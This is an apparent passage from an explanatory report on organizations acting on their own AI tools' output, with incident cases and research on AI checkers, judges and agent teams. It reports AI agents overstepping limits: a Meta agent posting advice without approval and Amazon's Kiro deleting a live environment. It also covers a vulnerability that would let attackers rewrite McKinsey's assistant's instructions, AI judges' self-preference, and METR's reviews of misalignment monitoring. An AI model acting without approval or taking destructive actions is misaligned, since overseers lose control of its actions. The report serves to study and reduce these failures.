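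The medical results may also overstate or understate the problem in an office. A radiologist has the mammogram on the screen and years of training in reading it, so they can see the evidence against a wrong suggestion. The insurer's employee often asks the AI because they have no opinion of their own, and has to open another document to find the error. That could make errors easier to miss. But a clause that says "seven years" shows whether the answer is wrong more clearly than a blurry shadow on a mammogram does.

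A company can also change how staff use an assistant without renaming it. It might put the assistant's answer at the top of each complaint file, so that staff see it before they have thought about the case, or give them twice as many files because the assistant saves time. The same changes would probably make staff check a public chatbot less too. Researchers who found in a survey that staff checked the company assistant less could easily attribute this to the company's branding when the workload was the cause.

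## Incidents in which organizations acted on their own AI's output

An organization's ownership of an AI tool can contribute to an incident in two ways. People may check the output less because the tool is official, or the tool may have access to files, forums and live systems that an outside chatbot cannot reach. News reports and official inquiries provide good evidence that access matters but almost none about trust, because they rarely include accounts of what the people involved were thinking.

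The table summarizes six cases in which someone, or the software itself, acted on AI output that appears to have been wrong. In the last two, the AI did not belong to the organization that used it.

| Case | What the AI produced | How it arrived | Who acted | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, March 2026 | Wrong technical advice | A post on an internal forum | An employee | Testing the advice first |
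| Amazon's cloud business, December 2025 | A destructive change to a live system | The tool made the change directly | The tool, with an engineer's permissions | A second person's approval |
| Amazon's online shop, early 2026 | Wrong advice drawn from an old wiki | An AI tool for staff | An engineer | Comparing the advice with current guidance |
| US immigration agency, 2025 | Wrong labels on recruits | The hiring process | The agency, when it assigned training | Reading the résumés |
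| West Midlands Police, October 2025 | A football match that never happened | A Copilot search, then a police report | Police, who gave the report to an advisory group | Review by intelligence staff |
| Deloitte Australia, July 2025 | Probably, invented references | A consultant's report | The government department that published it | Deloitte's own review |

### Wrong advice on Meta's internal forum

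In March 2026 a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal company forum. An engineer asked an in-house AI agent (software that can take actions as well as write answers) to analyze it. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report. The Verge reported in *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) that only the engineer was supposed to see the reply. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could open company and user data they weren't authorized to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

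Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled" and that the agent had only answered a question, which a human could also have done. The employee knew that the answer came from a bot, as shown by a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply in the thread. In Clayton's view, the engineer who acted on the advice could have prevented the incident by knowing better or making other checks. The Verge objected that a human might have tested the advice before sharing it.

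Clayton is right that bad advice from a colleague could have exposed the same data. But colleagues normally read what they post, and nobody had approved this answer. Someone on the forum might have assumed that the engineer who ran the agent had looked at the answer first, but no published account gives the employee's reasons. Although the disclaimer did not prevent this mistake, it may have led people to check other answers, and those cases would not have made the news.

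Meta's ownership of the agent clearly affected how the advice arrived. A public chatbot could not have posted on Meta's forum, so the engineer would have had to copy its answer there and might have noticed a problem while doing so. It is much less clear that the employee trusted the answer more because the agent was Meta's. The advice may not have been the only cause of the breach. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* says that Meta's internal report mentioned further, unspecified issues behind it. A source said there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access.

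### Two disputed incidents at Amazon

The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error'* reports that engineers at Amazon Web Services let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", which reportedly caused a 13-hour interruption. Employees told the newspaper that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required. The report also described an earlier outage involving an older assistant, Amazon Q Developer.

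Amazon published a reply blaming a misconfigured role, meaning the engineer's account had permissions it should not have had. The company said any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless users configure it otherwise.

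Amazon also called the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". But the Financial Times had quoted the company as saying that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. These statements could all be true if the second incident happened outside AWS.

The two accounts of the December incident disagree more about blame than about what happened. In both, the engineer's permissions were broad enough for the tool to do serious damage. Amazon reasonably argues that a person with those permissions could have done the same. However, an engineer who hands a problem to an agent may not expect it to delete a live system, which they would know they were doing if they typed the command themselves.

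The December incident can be explained without assuming that the engineers trusted Kiro because it was an official tool. Amazon also sells Kiro, and a customer who gave it the same permissions would run the same risk. Pressure to use the tool may have contributed. Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked whether they did, but the Financial Times did not report that this target influenced the engineers in December.

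Amazon's online shop had a separate series of outages in early 2026. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the newspaper's finding that someone deleted a reference to AI from an internal document before the meeting.

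Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless said the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon attributed a shop outage of nearly six hours, which press coverage often mentions, to a faulty software deployment. Nothing published connects that outage to the wiki.

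The wiki case is the clearest example of in-house access contributing to an error. Access to company documents is the best reason to trust an in-house assistant over a public chatbot, but here it led the assistant to repeat bad advice from an internal page. A public chatbot might have given different bad advice, but it could not have repeated that page. Amazon has not said whether the engineer relied on the tool because it could read company documents or was simply busy.

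### How a US agency misclassified its recruits

At US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an AI tool's output took effect without anyone having to be convinced it was right. The agency was trying to hire 10,000 officers by the end of 2025. NBC News' *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026) reported that the agency used AI to scan résumés for law enforcement experience. Recruits with that experience took four weeks of online training. Everyone else was supposed to spend eight weeks at an academy, on a course that included immigration law, gun handling and fitness tests.

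Two officials said the tool flagged anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer", including compliance officers and people who hoped to become ICE officers. It labelled most of the new applicants as experienced. ICE discovered the mistake more than a month into the recruitment drive and began reviewing résumés by hand.

The officials said many recruits had gone to field offices without proper training, although those offices probably trained them further before they went out on the street. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, called the error a "technological snag" affecting about 200 hires, who then went to the academy. It said nobody had started enforcement duties without appropriate training.

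Checking would have taken little time compared with the unnecessary training. If reading a résumé takes five minutes, reading one for each of the 10,000 planned hires would take about 830 hours. If all 200 misclassified recruits took the online course unnecessarily, they spent about 32,000 hours on it, assuming a 40-hour week. These times are guesses, but the difference is large enough that checking would still have taken less time even if they were well off.

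Borrowed authority probably had little to do with this. The label determined which course a recruit took, so staff could follow it without forming a view about whether the tool was reliable. The same could happen with an outside recruitment firm's tool if the agency put it at the same point in the process. The report also does not establish how sophisticated the tool was, and very simple software can match a single word.

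### Why some FDA staff checked more

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a counterexample, because some of its staff were wary of its assistant despite strong encouragement to use it. The agency launched the assistant, Elsa, in June 2025. Its AI chief, Jeremy Walsh, soon told an industry meeting that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when working on documents, because the system forces it to cite them. RAPS's *FDA* (2025) reported that Walsh later clarified that this applied only when staff used Elsa with document libraries. Otherwise, it could hallucinate like any other language model.

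Even the narrower assurance was stronger than citations alone can support, as the invented passages in Ahuja's tests showed.

The following month CNN interviewed current and former FDA employees. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* reports that three of them said Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. One said that anything they didn't have time to double-check was "unreliable". Another, quoted by Futurism, complained of losing time to the "heightened vigilance" Elsa required. Walsh acknowledged to CNN that Elsa was no different from many other models in this respect, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*.

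No report has identified a drug decision that rested on one of these errors. NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* reports that the commissioner, Marty Makary, said most staff used Elsa for its "organization abilities". His examples included finding studies, a task in which an invented study could do harm.

These employees apparently still used their own judgement despite the agency's endorsement. They may have become careful after seeing errors, or because the FDA told them in training and pop-up messages to verify answers. But about 6,000 people used Elsa each week, and the journalists heard from a handful. Someone who had believed an invented study would not have known to report it.

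### Errors that entered official reports

AI from outside an organization can also come to carry that organization's authority. In October 2025, West Midlands Police in England were advising on a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October, a safety advisory group, which brings together local bodies to advise on large events, recommended that no away fans receive tickets. After public criticism, the group planned to consider the question afresh on 24 October, and its chair asked the police for a written report.

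Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, found in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that the force's report described a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. A member of the force told inspectors that the mistake came from a Microsoft Copilot search. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had said that the force did not use AI to prepare the report. The JC reported that Guildford later admitted the AI error and apologized, and that the force had since stopped using Copilot.

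The force had specialists who could have checked the claim. But some of the report's contents never went through the force's intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. A parliamentary committee later said the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence", LBC reported.

AI was a small part of the problem. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and linked only the invented match to Copilot. Others exaggerated what had happened when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. For example, the report claimed that Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers, but Dutch police told inspectors the number was 1,200. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the police's case against the fans. Officers were apparently too ready to believe material that fitted their expectations, whether a person or AI had produced it.

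Copilot carried Microsoft's name, so the force's name cannot explain why the person who searched with it believed the answer. Copilot still resembled an in-house system in some ways, because the force was able to turn it off and had probably provided it to staff. The advisory group, however, received the invented match as a statement of fact in a police report, which gave the claim an authority that a Copilot answer alone would not have had.

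In a similar case in Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the department's system for enforcing the rules for welfare recipients. According to Fortune (2025), the report cost about 290,000 US dollars, cited research papers that did not exist, and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the errors after the department published it.

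Emails later released by the department (DEWR) show that a media enquiry prompted by an academic led a senior official to demand an explanation from Deloitte. In an apology letter, Deloitte (2025) accepted that it had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes", and it agreed to a partial refund. The letter does not mention AI, but Deloitte disclosed in the corrected report that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Rudge considered this an admission that AI had caused the errors.

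According to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), the department held the licence for the AI system and hosted it on its own cloud account. Deloitte's consultants were therefore using their client's system, and the department received the system's output under Deloitte's name. The department may reasonably have expected a large consulting firm to check its own references. Rudge had no part in the project, so he had no reason to assume that someone else had checked them.

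### Horizon and the defence of an official system

The British Post Office had a much more serious failure with ordinary accounting software. From 1999 its branches used Horizon, a system that Fujitsu built and maintained. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often held the person running the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon evidence. In 2019 the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that faults in the software could have caused such shortfalls. Legislation overturned the convictions in 2024.

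Many of the people using Horizon doubted it and told the Post Office so. The Post Office accused people of theft without first having the software independently investigated. In-house status may have mattered because admitting a fault would have cast doubt on the Post Office's accounts and earlier prosecutions. A company that has promoted an AI assistant to all its staff could have a similar but weaker motive to dismiss errors they report.

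### The untested danger to McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal assistant, searches the firm's own research and is available to more than 43,000 employees. In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published in March 2026, the security company CodeWall described a vulnerability that would have let an attacker rewrite the instructions governing Lilli's answers. CodeWall reported the problem on 1 March, and McKinsey fixed it the next day. McKinsey told The Stack that it had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized party had accessed confidential client information.

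CodeWall warned that an attacker could have altered financial models or strategic advice, and predicted that consultants "would trust the output because it came from their own internal tool". This is the idea of borrowed authority, but CodeWall did not test it. It reported no changes to Lilli's instructions and did not show altered answers to any consultants. CodeWall also sells security testing, so it benefits when clients worry about such attacks.

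The danger is plausible even if consultants trust Lilli for good reasons. An audit that found hundreds of correct drafts would no longer apply once someone had secretly changed the system's instructions, but consultants would still see the same logo and login page and remember the same good answers. Lilli cites its source documents, so a consultant who opened them might notice that an answer did not match. The case shows that there was an opportunity for harm, but it does not show that staff accepted altered advice.

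### When a second person's approval helps

Amazon responded to the Kiro incident mainly by requiring peer review for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. It also trained staff. The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access by AI agents.

What happened at Amazon's online shop is less certain. The Financial Times reported that a briefing note from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that such engineers did not need this approval. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that Treadwell also planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

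A second approval is most useful when an error would be expensive. In the earlier example, a check costs $15 and catches three in four errors. A second check of the same quality can catch only errors that the first one missed, so if each remaining error costs $1,000, it pays for itself only when more than 8% of the original answers are wrong. If an error could take down a service and cost $100,000, that threshold falls to 0.08%. Requiring a second approval for every AI-assisted change would waste much of the reviewers' time, but requiring one before deleting a live system is easy to justify.

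The two people also have to check independently. Two careful reviewers who each catch three in four errors would together miss about 6%. If each checks less carefully because the other is there, and catches only half, they would together miss 25%, the same as one careful reviewer. Walsh said the FDA was unlikely to release something that many people had not reviewed, but having many reviewers helps only if they look for errors. Reviewers also need a better source than the AI had. At Amazon's shop, a second engineer who consulted the same outdated wiki would probably have approved the same bad advice.

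Limiting what a tool can do also helps, because the limits work even when nobody notices a mistake. An agent without permission to delete a live system cannot delete it, however carelessly an engineer reads its plan. The Meta case suggests that software should enforce approval as well, because an agent that can post an answer before a person approves it can skip the approval step. Neither company has published figures showing whether its incidents became rarer after it changed its rules.

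### The limits of incident reports

None of these cases has a baseline error rate for comparison. CodeWall says that McKinsey staff send Lilli more than 500,000 prompts a month. If 1% of the answers contained an error, there would be more than 5,000 faulty answers a month, and the press would never report most of them. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not publish the rates. Counting incidents by type of tool would not show whether staff check in-house output less. If staff use a company assistant four times as often as public chatbots, and the two are equally accurate and equally well checked, the company assistant will cause about four times as many incidents.

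Reporting is also selective. Outages and leaks attract attention, while an insurer that deletes a file two years early may never notice the mistake. Companies rarely publish detailed accounts of their failures, and The Stack notes that AWS releases only about one full post-mortem a year. When an error reaches the press, repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Several outlets covered the Meta incident, but much of what they wrote came from The Information's report and Meta's response to it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) rests on one article from The Verge and describes nearly every step as reported or alleged.

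The cause can be disputed even in well-documented cases. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes the ban on Maccabi fans to Copilot's error. But the advisory group first recommended the ban eight days before it received the report with the invented match. This does not entirely rule out an earlier influence, because Cooke thought the inaccuracies would already have been in the commanders' minds. The IOPC (2026), which investigates police misconduct, says the report "underpinned" the decision. Its investigation covers a staff member who allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The false match may have helped sustain a decision the group had already made.

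People who describe an incident often have an interest in how others see it. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has a reason to blame "user error", while employees who dislike pressure to use those tools have a reason to blame the AI. Both explanations can be partly right, since a wrong answer usually does damage only when a person or a system fails to stop it.

A company could learn more from its own records than from press reports. The insurer could log the AI errors that staff catch as well as the ones that cause harm, noting which tool made each error and whether anyone opened the source. It would also need to count each tool's answers and audit a random sample for errors that nobody noticed. Staff are more likely to report mistakes if they won't get into trouble for it. In their public replies, Meta and Amazon both pointed to what an engineer had done wrong, which may discourage reporting.

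## When another AI reads or checks the output

Another AI may read the assistant's answer before the insurer's employee does. A second agent could copy the five-year figure into a letter to the customer, and a third model could review the letter before it goes out. Experiments give two reasons to doubt that these models will check the company assistant as strictly as any other source, even though they have no deadline pressure and no boss to blame. Agents often accept a claim from a tool without comparing it with evidence they already have, and a model that checks another model's work may make the same mistakes or favour the other model's style.

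### Agents that accept a tool's claims

*Trusting the Tool*, published in October 2026, tested language models that audit code for security flaws. The study used 916 C and C++ functions, each in a flawed and a repaired version. Most audits came with notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true, while others falsely reported a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing check as missing (a false alarm). The study covered 16,572 audits by eleven model configurations from four vendors.

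False assurances lowered some models' accuracy, while false alarms did not significantly lower it in any of the eleven configurations. One model, deepseek-chat, caught 75% of the flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. False assurances also lowered accuracy by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of seven other models. False alarms about repaired functions raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 67% to 79%, apparently because they prompted the model to look for the check, which it then found.

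The models seem to have missed the false assurances mainly because they did not check them. Deepseek-chat disputed notes containing a false alarm in 80% of its answers, but notes containing a false assurance in only 28%. When asked separately only to check the claims, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but the gain on new functions was much smaller and could be due to chance. Checking each claim in a separate step and then showing the auditing model which claims the code contradicted worked better. On unseen functions with false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66%. A second model's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, but that gain could also be due to chance.

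The researchers never varied the name of the analyser, so the study shows that models accept reassuring claims too easily, but it doesn't show that they trust some sources more than others. Roy and colleagues varied the stated source in their August 2026 pilot. Four of Anthropic's Claude models answered yes-or-no questions about 20 radiology images. Each model first answered from the image alone, then received a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool it could call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

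| Model | Cases it first answered correctly | Gave up the right answer after the tool's finding | Gave up the right answer after the "radiologist's" finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 7.7% | 76.9% |

Opus 5 gave up 10 of 13 right answers when the finding came from the supposed radiologist and 1 of 13 when it came from the tool. The word "radiologist" may not explain the difference, because the findings were also delivered differently. The radiologist's finding arrived as ordinary text in the conversation, where a user's own statements would appear. The tool's arrived as structured data, and the models saw it only if they called the tool. Sonnet 5 did not call it in 7 of its 15 cases, and in the other 8 it gave up 3 right answers (37.5%). The percentages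 are rough because Roy and colleagues stopped short of the 251 cases they had planned.

The models' explanations rarely showed that their answers had changed. In one case, Opus 5 first described a normally curved diaphragm. After being given the false finding, it reported that the curve was gone, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". Someone who read only the second explanation would think the model had seen this in the image.

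Studies of models judging other models' work give cleaner evidence that labels affect them. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models pick sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rate the sets. The models scored a set 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it credited another language model. The set's actual source made no difference. Labeling research proposals as the model's own also raised their overall ratings by about 0.2 points out of 10, though it lowered their feasibility ratings. The paper cites a study by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores from three commercial judges and "Gemini" lowered them.

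A name can therefore change how a model rates identical content. None of these studies used the name of the organization that runs the model, and rating a story idea is different from checking a fact. No one has tested whether AI agents or employees check output less when it is labeled "our company assistant" than when it is labeled "an outside chatbot".

### Judges that favour their own model's answers

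Companies that cannot pay people to read every answer often have a model grade them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did.

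Comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer matters because a good model should often prefer its own work. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of their competitors, but the other judges also ranked them first overall, and it placed them only 0.97 places higher than those judges did. This gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest for a Qwen model, at 0.32. Hiding the models' names would do little to reduce the bias, which was slightly smaller on average when the judges could see the names (1.15 places against 1.24 on the same questions).

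This shows that the judges disagreed in a self-serving direction, not that they were wrong. The physicians' own review of the answers was incomplete, so nobody could yet say whose rankings matched expert opinion. Some earlier evidence of self-preference also had a simpler explanation. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that a model might beat a much weaker rival every time, in which case it would be right to always prefer its own output. According to Chae and colleagues, that paper attributes almost 90% of the self-preference it measured to judges' difficulty in assessing quality.

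In the unlabelled part of their experiment, Chae and colleagues found no self-preference after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the harshness of the judges, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. This need not conflict with the medical result, because the models chose among story elements that were already written, whereas the medical answers were in each model's own writing style. Ansari and colleagues suspect that judges respond to features such as style, formatting and habits of reasoning. Recognition may add to the effect, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found stronger self-preference when judges identified an output as their own.

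For the insurer, the practical risk is a biased comparison between tools. If a judge built on the assistant's own model rates the assistant above a public chatbot, some of the lead may arise because the judge gives higher scores to prose that is familiar to it.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Even a judge with no favourites can fail, because it may believe the same false things as the writer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for how often two checkers both accept a false statement:

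**p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements that the first and second checkers accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The two careful reviewers in the earlier example each miss a quarter of the errors, and their ρ is zero, so about 6% of errors get past both. If ρ were 0.36, 13% would get past both.

Using a checker from another model family may do little to reduce shared misses. In tests of 15 open-weights models, Gorbett and colleagues found that it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, using one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. In the example, that would reduce the shared misses from 13% to about 11%, while keeping the same family but halving each checker's own error rate would reduce them to 5.5%. In the tests themselves, shared acceptance of false claims fell from 9.8% to 8.9%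 with that method when families were mixed, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Better models also share more of their remaining errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The researchers calculated that the three votes carried about as much information as 1.4 independent votes. Ten judges, made by prompting each of five weaker models in two ways, carried about as much as 3.5 independent votes.

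Evidence is mixed on whether a checker from a different vendor is less likely to share the original model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. Using a different type of model as the judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized grading model, although some of these "errors" may reflect disagreement among the human raters.

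An AI check can still be worth running because it is cheap. If it costs ten cents and catches half of the errors, it pays for itself whenever more than 0.02% of answers contain a $1,000 error. The insurer should be more careful about letting staff skip their own check after an AI check. Three models that have never seen the current records policy may all give five years as the answer, which adds little evidence that it is correct. Matching quotations against the source text, as Ahuja did, gives much better evidence. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing AI judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers to find the mistakes the judges share.

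### When generated text becomes company knowledge

Suppose the employee pastes the assistant's paragraph on complaint records into the company wiki, with a note that AI wrote it, and a later editor deletes the note. The next time someone asks about complaint records, the assistant retrieves the page and cites it. An employee who opens the link will see the five-year figure and reasonably conclude that the company has confirmed it, although the figure came from the assistant's own earlier answer.

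Part of this loop already operates at Amazon. *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a system of agents on the support desk of an internal testing service. One agent used the service's documentation to draft answers to support tickets. When an engineer's answer contained something the documentation lacked, other agents recorded the gap and drafted new text, which a person had to approve. In 43 days the system handled 499 tickets and found 92 gaps. For 35 repaired gaps, the first agent used the updated documentation to answer the original ticket again, and a panel of AI judges preferred the new answer in 71.4% of cases.

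AI-drafted text thus entered an organization's documentation and improved later AI answers. Engineers often supplied the missing facts, which makes this very different from a model reusing its own guesses. Masoero kept human approval because a wrong correction "becomes an authoritative answer for many downstream users and their agents", but did not measure how long reviewers spent on the drafts.

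In the same deployment, a judge from the agent's own model family was stricter than the judging panel from other families, which is a small counterexample to self-preference. The related judge marked 164 of the agent's 1,121 factual statements as wrong, while the panel found that 57 contradicted the engineers' answers.

The evidence for the harmful version of the loop comes from simulations. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, had models answer questions from web pages, turned the answers into articles, and added those articles to the sources for the next round. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. Adding just one of the model's own articles was often enough to start this, and models cited their own articles more often than the articles' share of the sources would predict.

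The researchers work at a marketing firm and mostly asked questions with no single right answer, such as who the best video streamers are. An insurer wants the same answer about its records policy every time, so uniform answers are not the danger there. The preference the researchers found for self-written sources is more relevant, because it might lead an assistant to cite the wiki page instead of the policy.

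Experiments on AI agents' memory show that stored errors can persist. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers altered facts in an agent's memory. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the altered facts were still there, and 97% of the resulting wrong answers cited them. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that repairing the memory worked better than repairing the affected later questions. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes reusing a stored error from writing it into a new record, and notes that errors do not inevitably multiply. In the insurer's case, deleting the wiki page would stop the error's reuse unless the assistant had already helped write three more pages based on it.

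Source labels that stay with an AI's output can help people stop errors from passing from one AI to another. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes a project team that shared a wiki with AI agents. One agent's answer included a source line beginning "Prior knowledge of", which showed that the agent had used its training data when it could not read the web page it was supposed to use. The team then checked whether the same problem had affected earlier experiments, which was possible only because the wiki had kept the sources.

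None of these sources documents the whole sequence in a real organization, in which unlabelled AI text enters a knowledge base and an error in it is later repeated as company fact. Amazon's incident shows that an outdated internal wiki page can mislead an AI tool, but Amazon did not say that AI had written the page.

### Teams of agents that check less

Dividing work among several agents can weaken checking even when they all run on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between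 them.

Teams chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built the software than when one agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so results on one task did not predict results on the other.

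The researchers attribute the gap between teams and single agents mainly to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer on a team worked on one part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished system on patient records or to fix a problem they found. On the sepsis task, the single agent's lead averaged 24 points across all five models. It fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the system, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The link between these steps and the gap was weaker for news recommendations.

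Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, raised the sepsis score by an average of 26 points, though the benefit was uneven on two models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification raised the score by 32 points and was the most reliable remedy. In a separate set of consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect with one older model.

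Catching more sepsis raised the scores but also meant treating more patients. The study also used only Claude models, including one that judged from the transcripts who had tested what. Its result still resembles the earlier finding that people make fewer automation errors when they are accountable for accuracy. If the insurer uses several agents on a complaint, it could make one of them responsible for the final letter, including the parts the others wrote.

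### AI developers that rely on their own models

AI developers depend most on in-house AI. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed code instead of writing it line by line.

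Anthropic (2026) estimated in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. Research on model judges suggests that those ratings could be biased, but nothing published shows in which direction.

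METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic twice that autumn. Its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, or acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

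In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speedup. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

None of these sources shows that staff at an AI developer checked a model's work less because it was their own company's model. METR's criticism of the monitoring is evidence of weak oversight, which could have many causes. The volume of code is a simpler worry, and it applies whichever company's model wrote the code. An engineer who spent as much time reading code as in 2024, but had 45 times as much to read, would have about 2% as long for each line. Anthropic's engineers may also know Claude's faults unusually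 well, which could make them more careful. An experiment like the one proposed for the insurer could show whether the name matters by labelling the same code as Claude's or a competitor's.

### Outside evaluators with staff-like access

Two developers have since given outsiders inside access to examine their work. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic (2026) said it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

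In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

These evaluators have less reason than staff to assume that a colleague has already checked something, and they can see records that other outside critics cannot. But they depend on the company for access, and the public sees only what the company lets them publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November assessment, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason to withhold it, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement of it.

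## Interface changes that prompt people to check

Unlike an outside evaluator, who judges a whole system, the insurer's employee has to judge a single answer, often in a minute or two. The company can make that easier by changing the screen where the answer appears, for example by adding a warning or showing the records policy next to the answer. Such a change is useful if it helps people reject wrong answers while still accepting right ones, but some changes only make people accept fewer answers, right or wrong.

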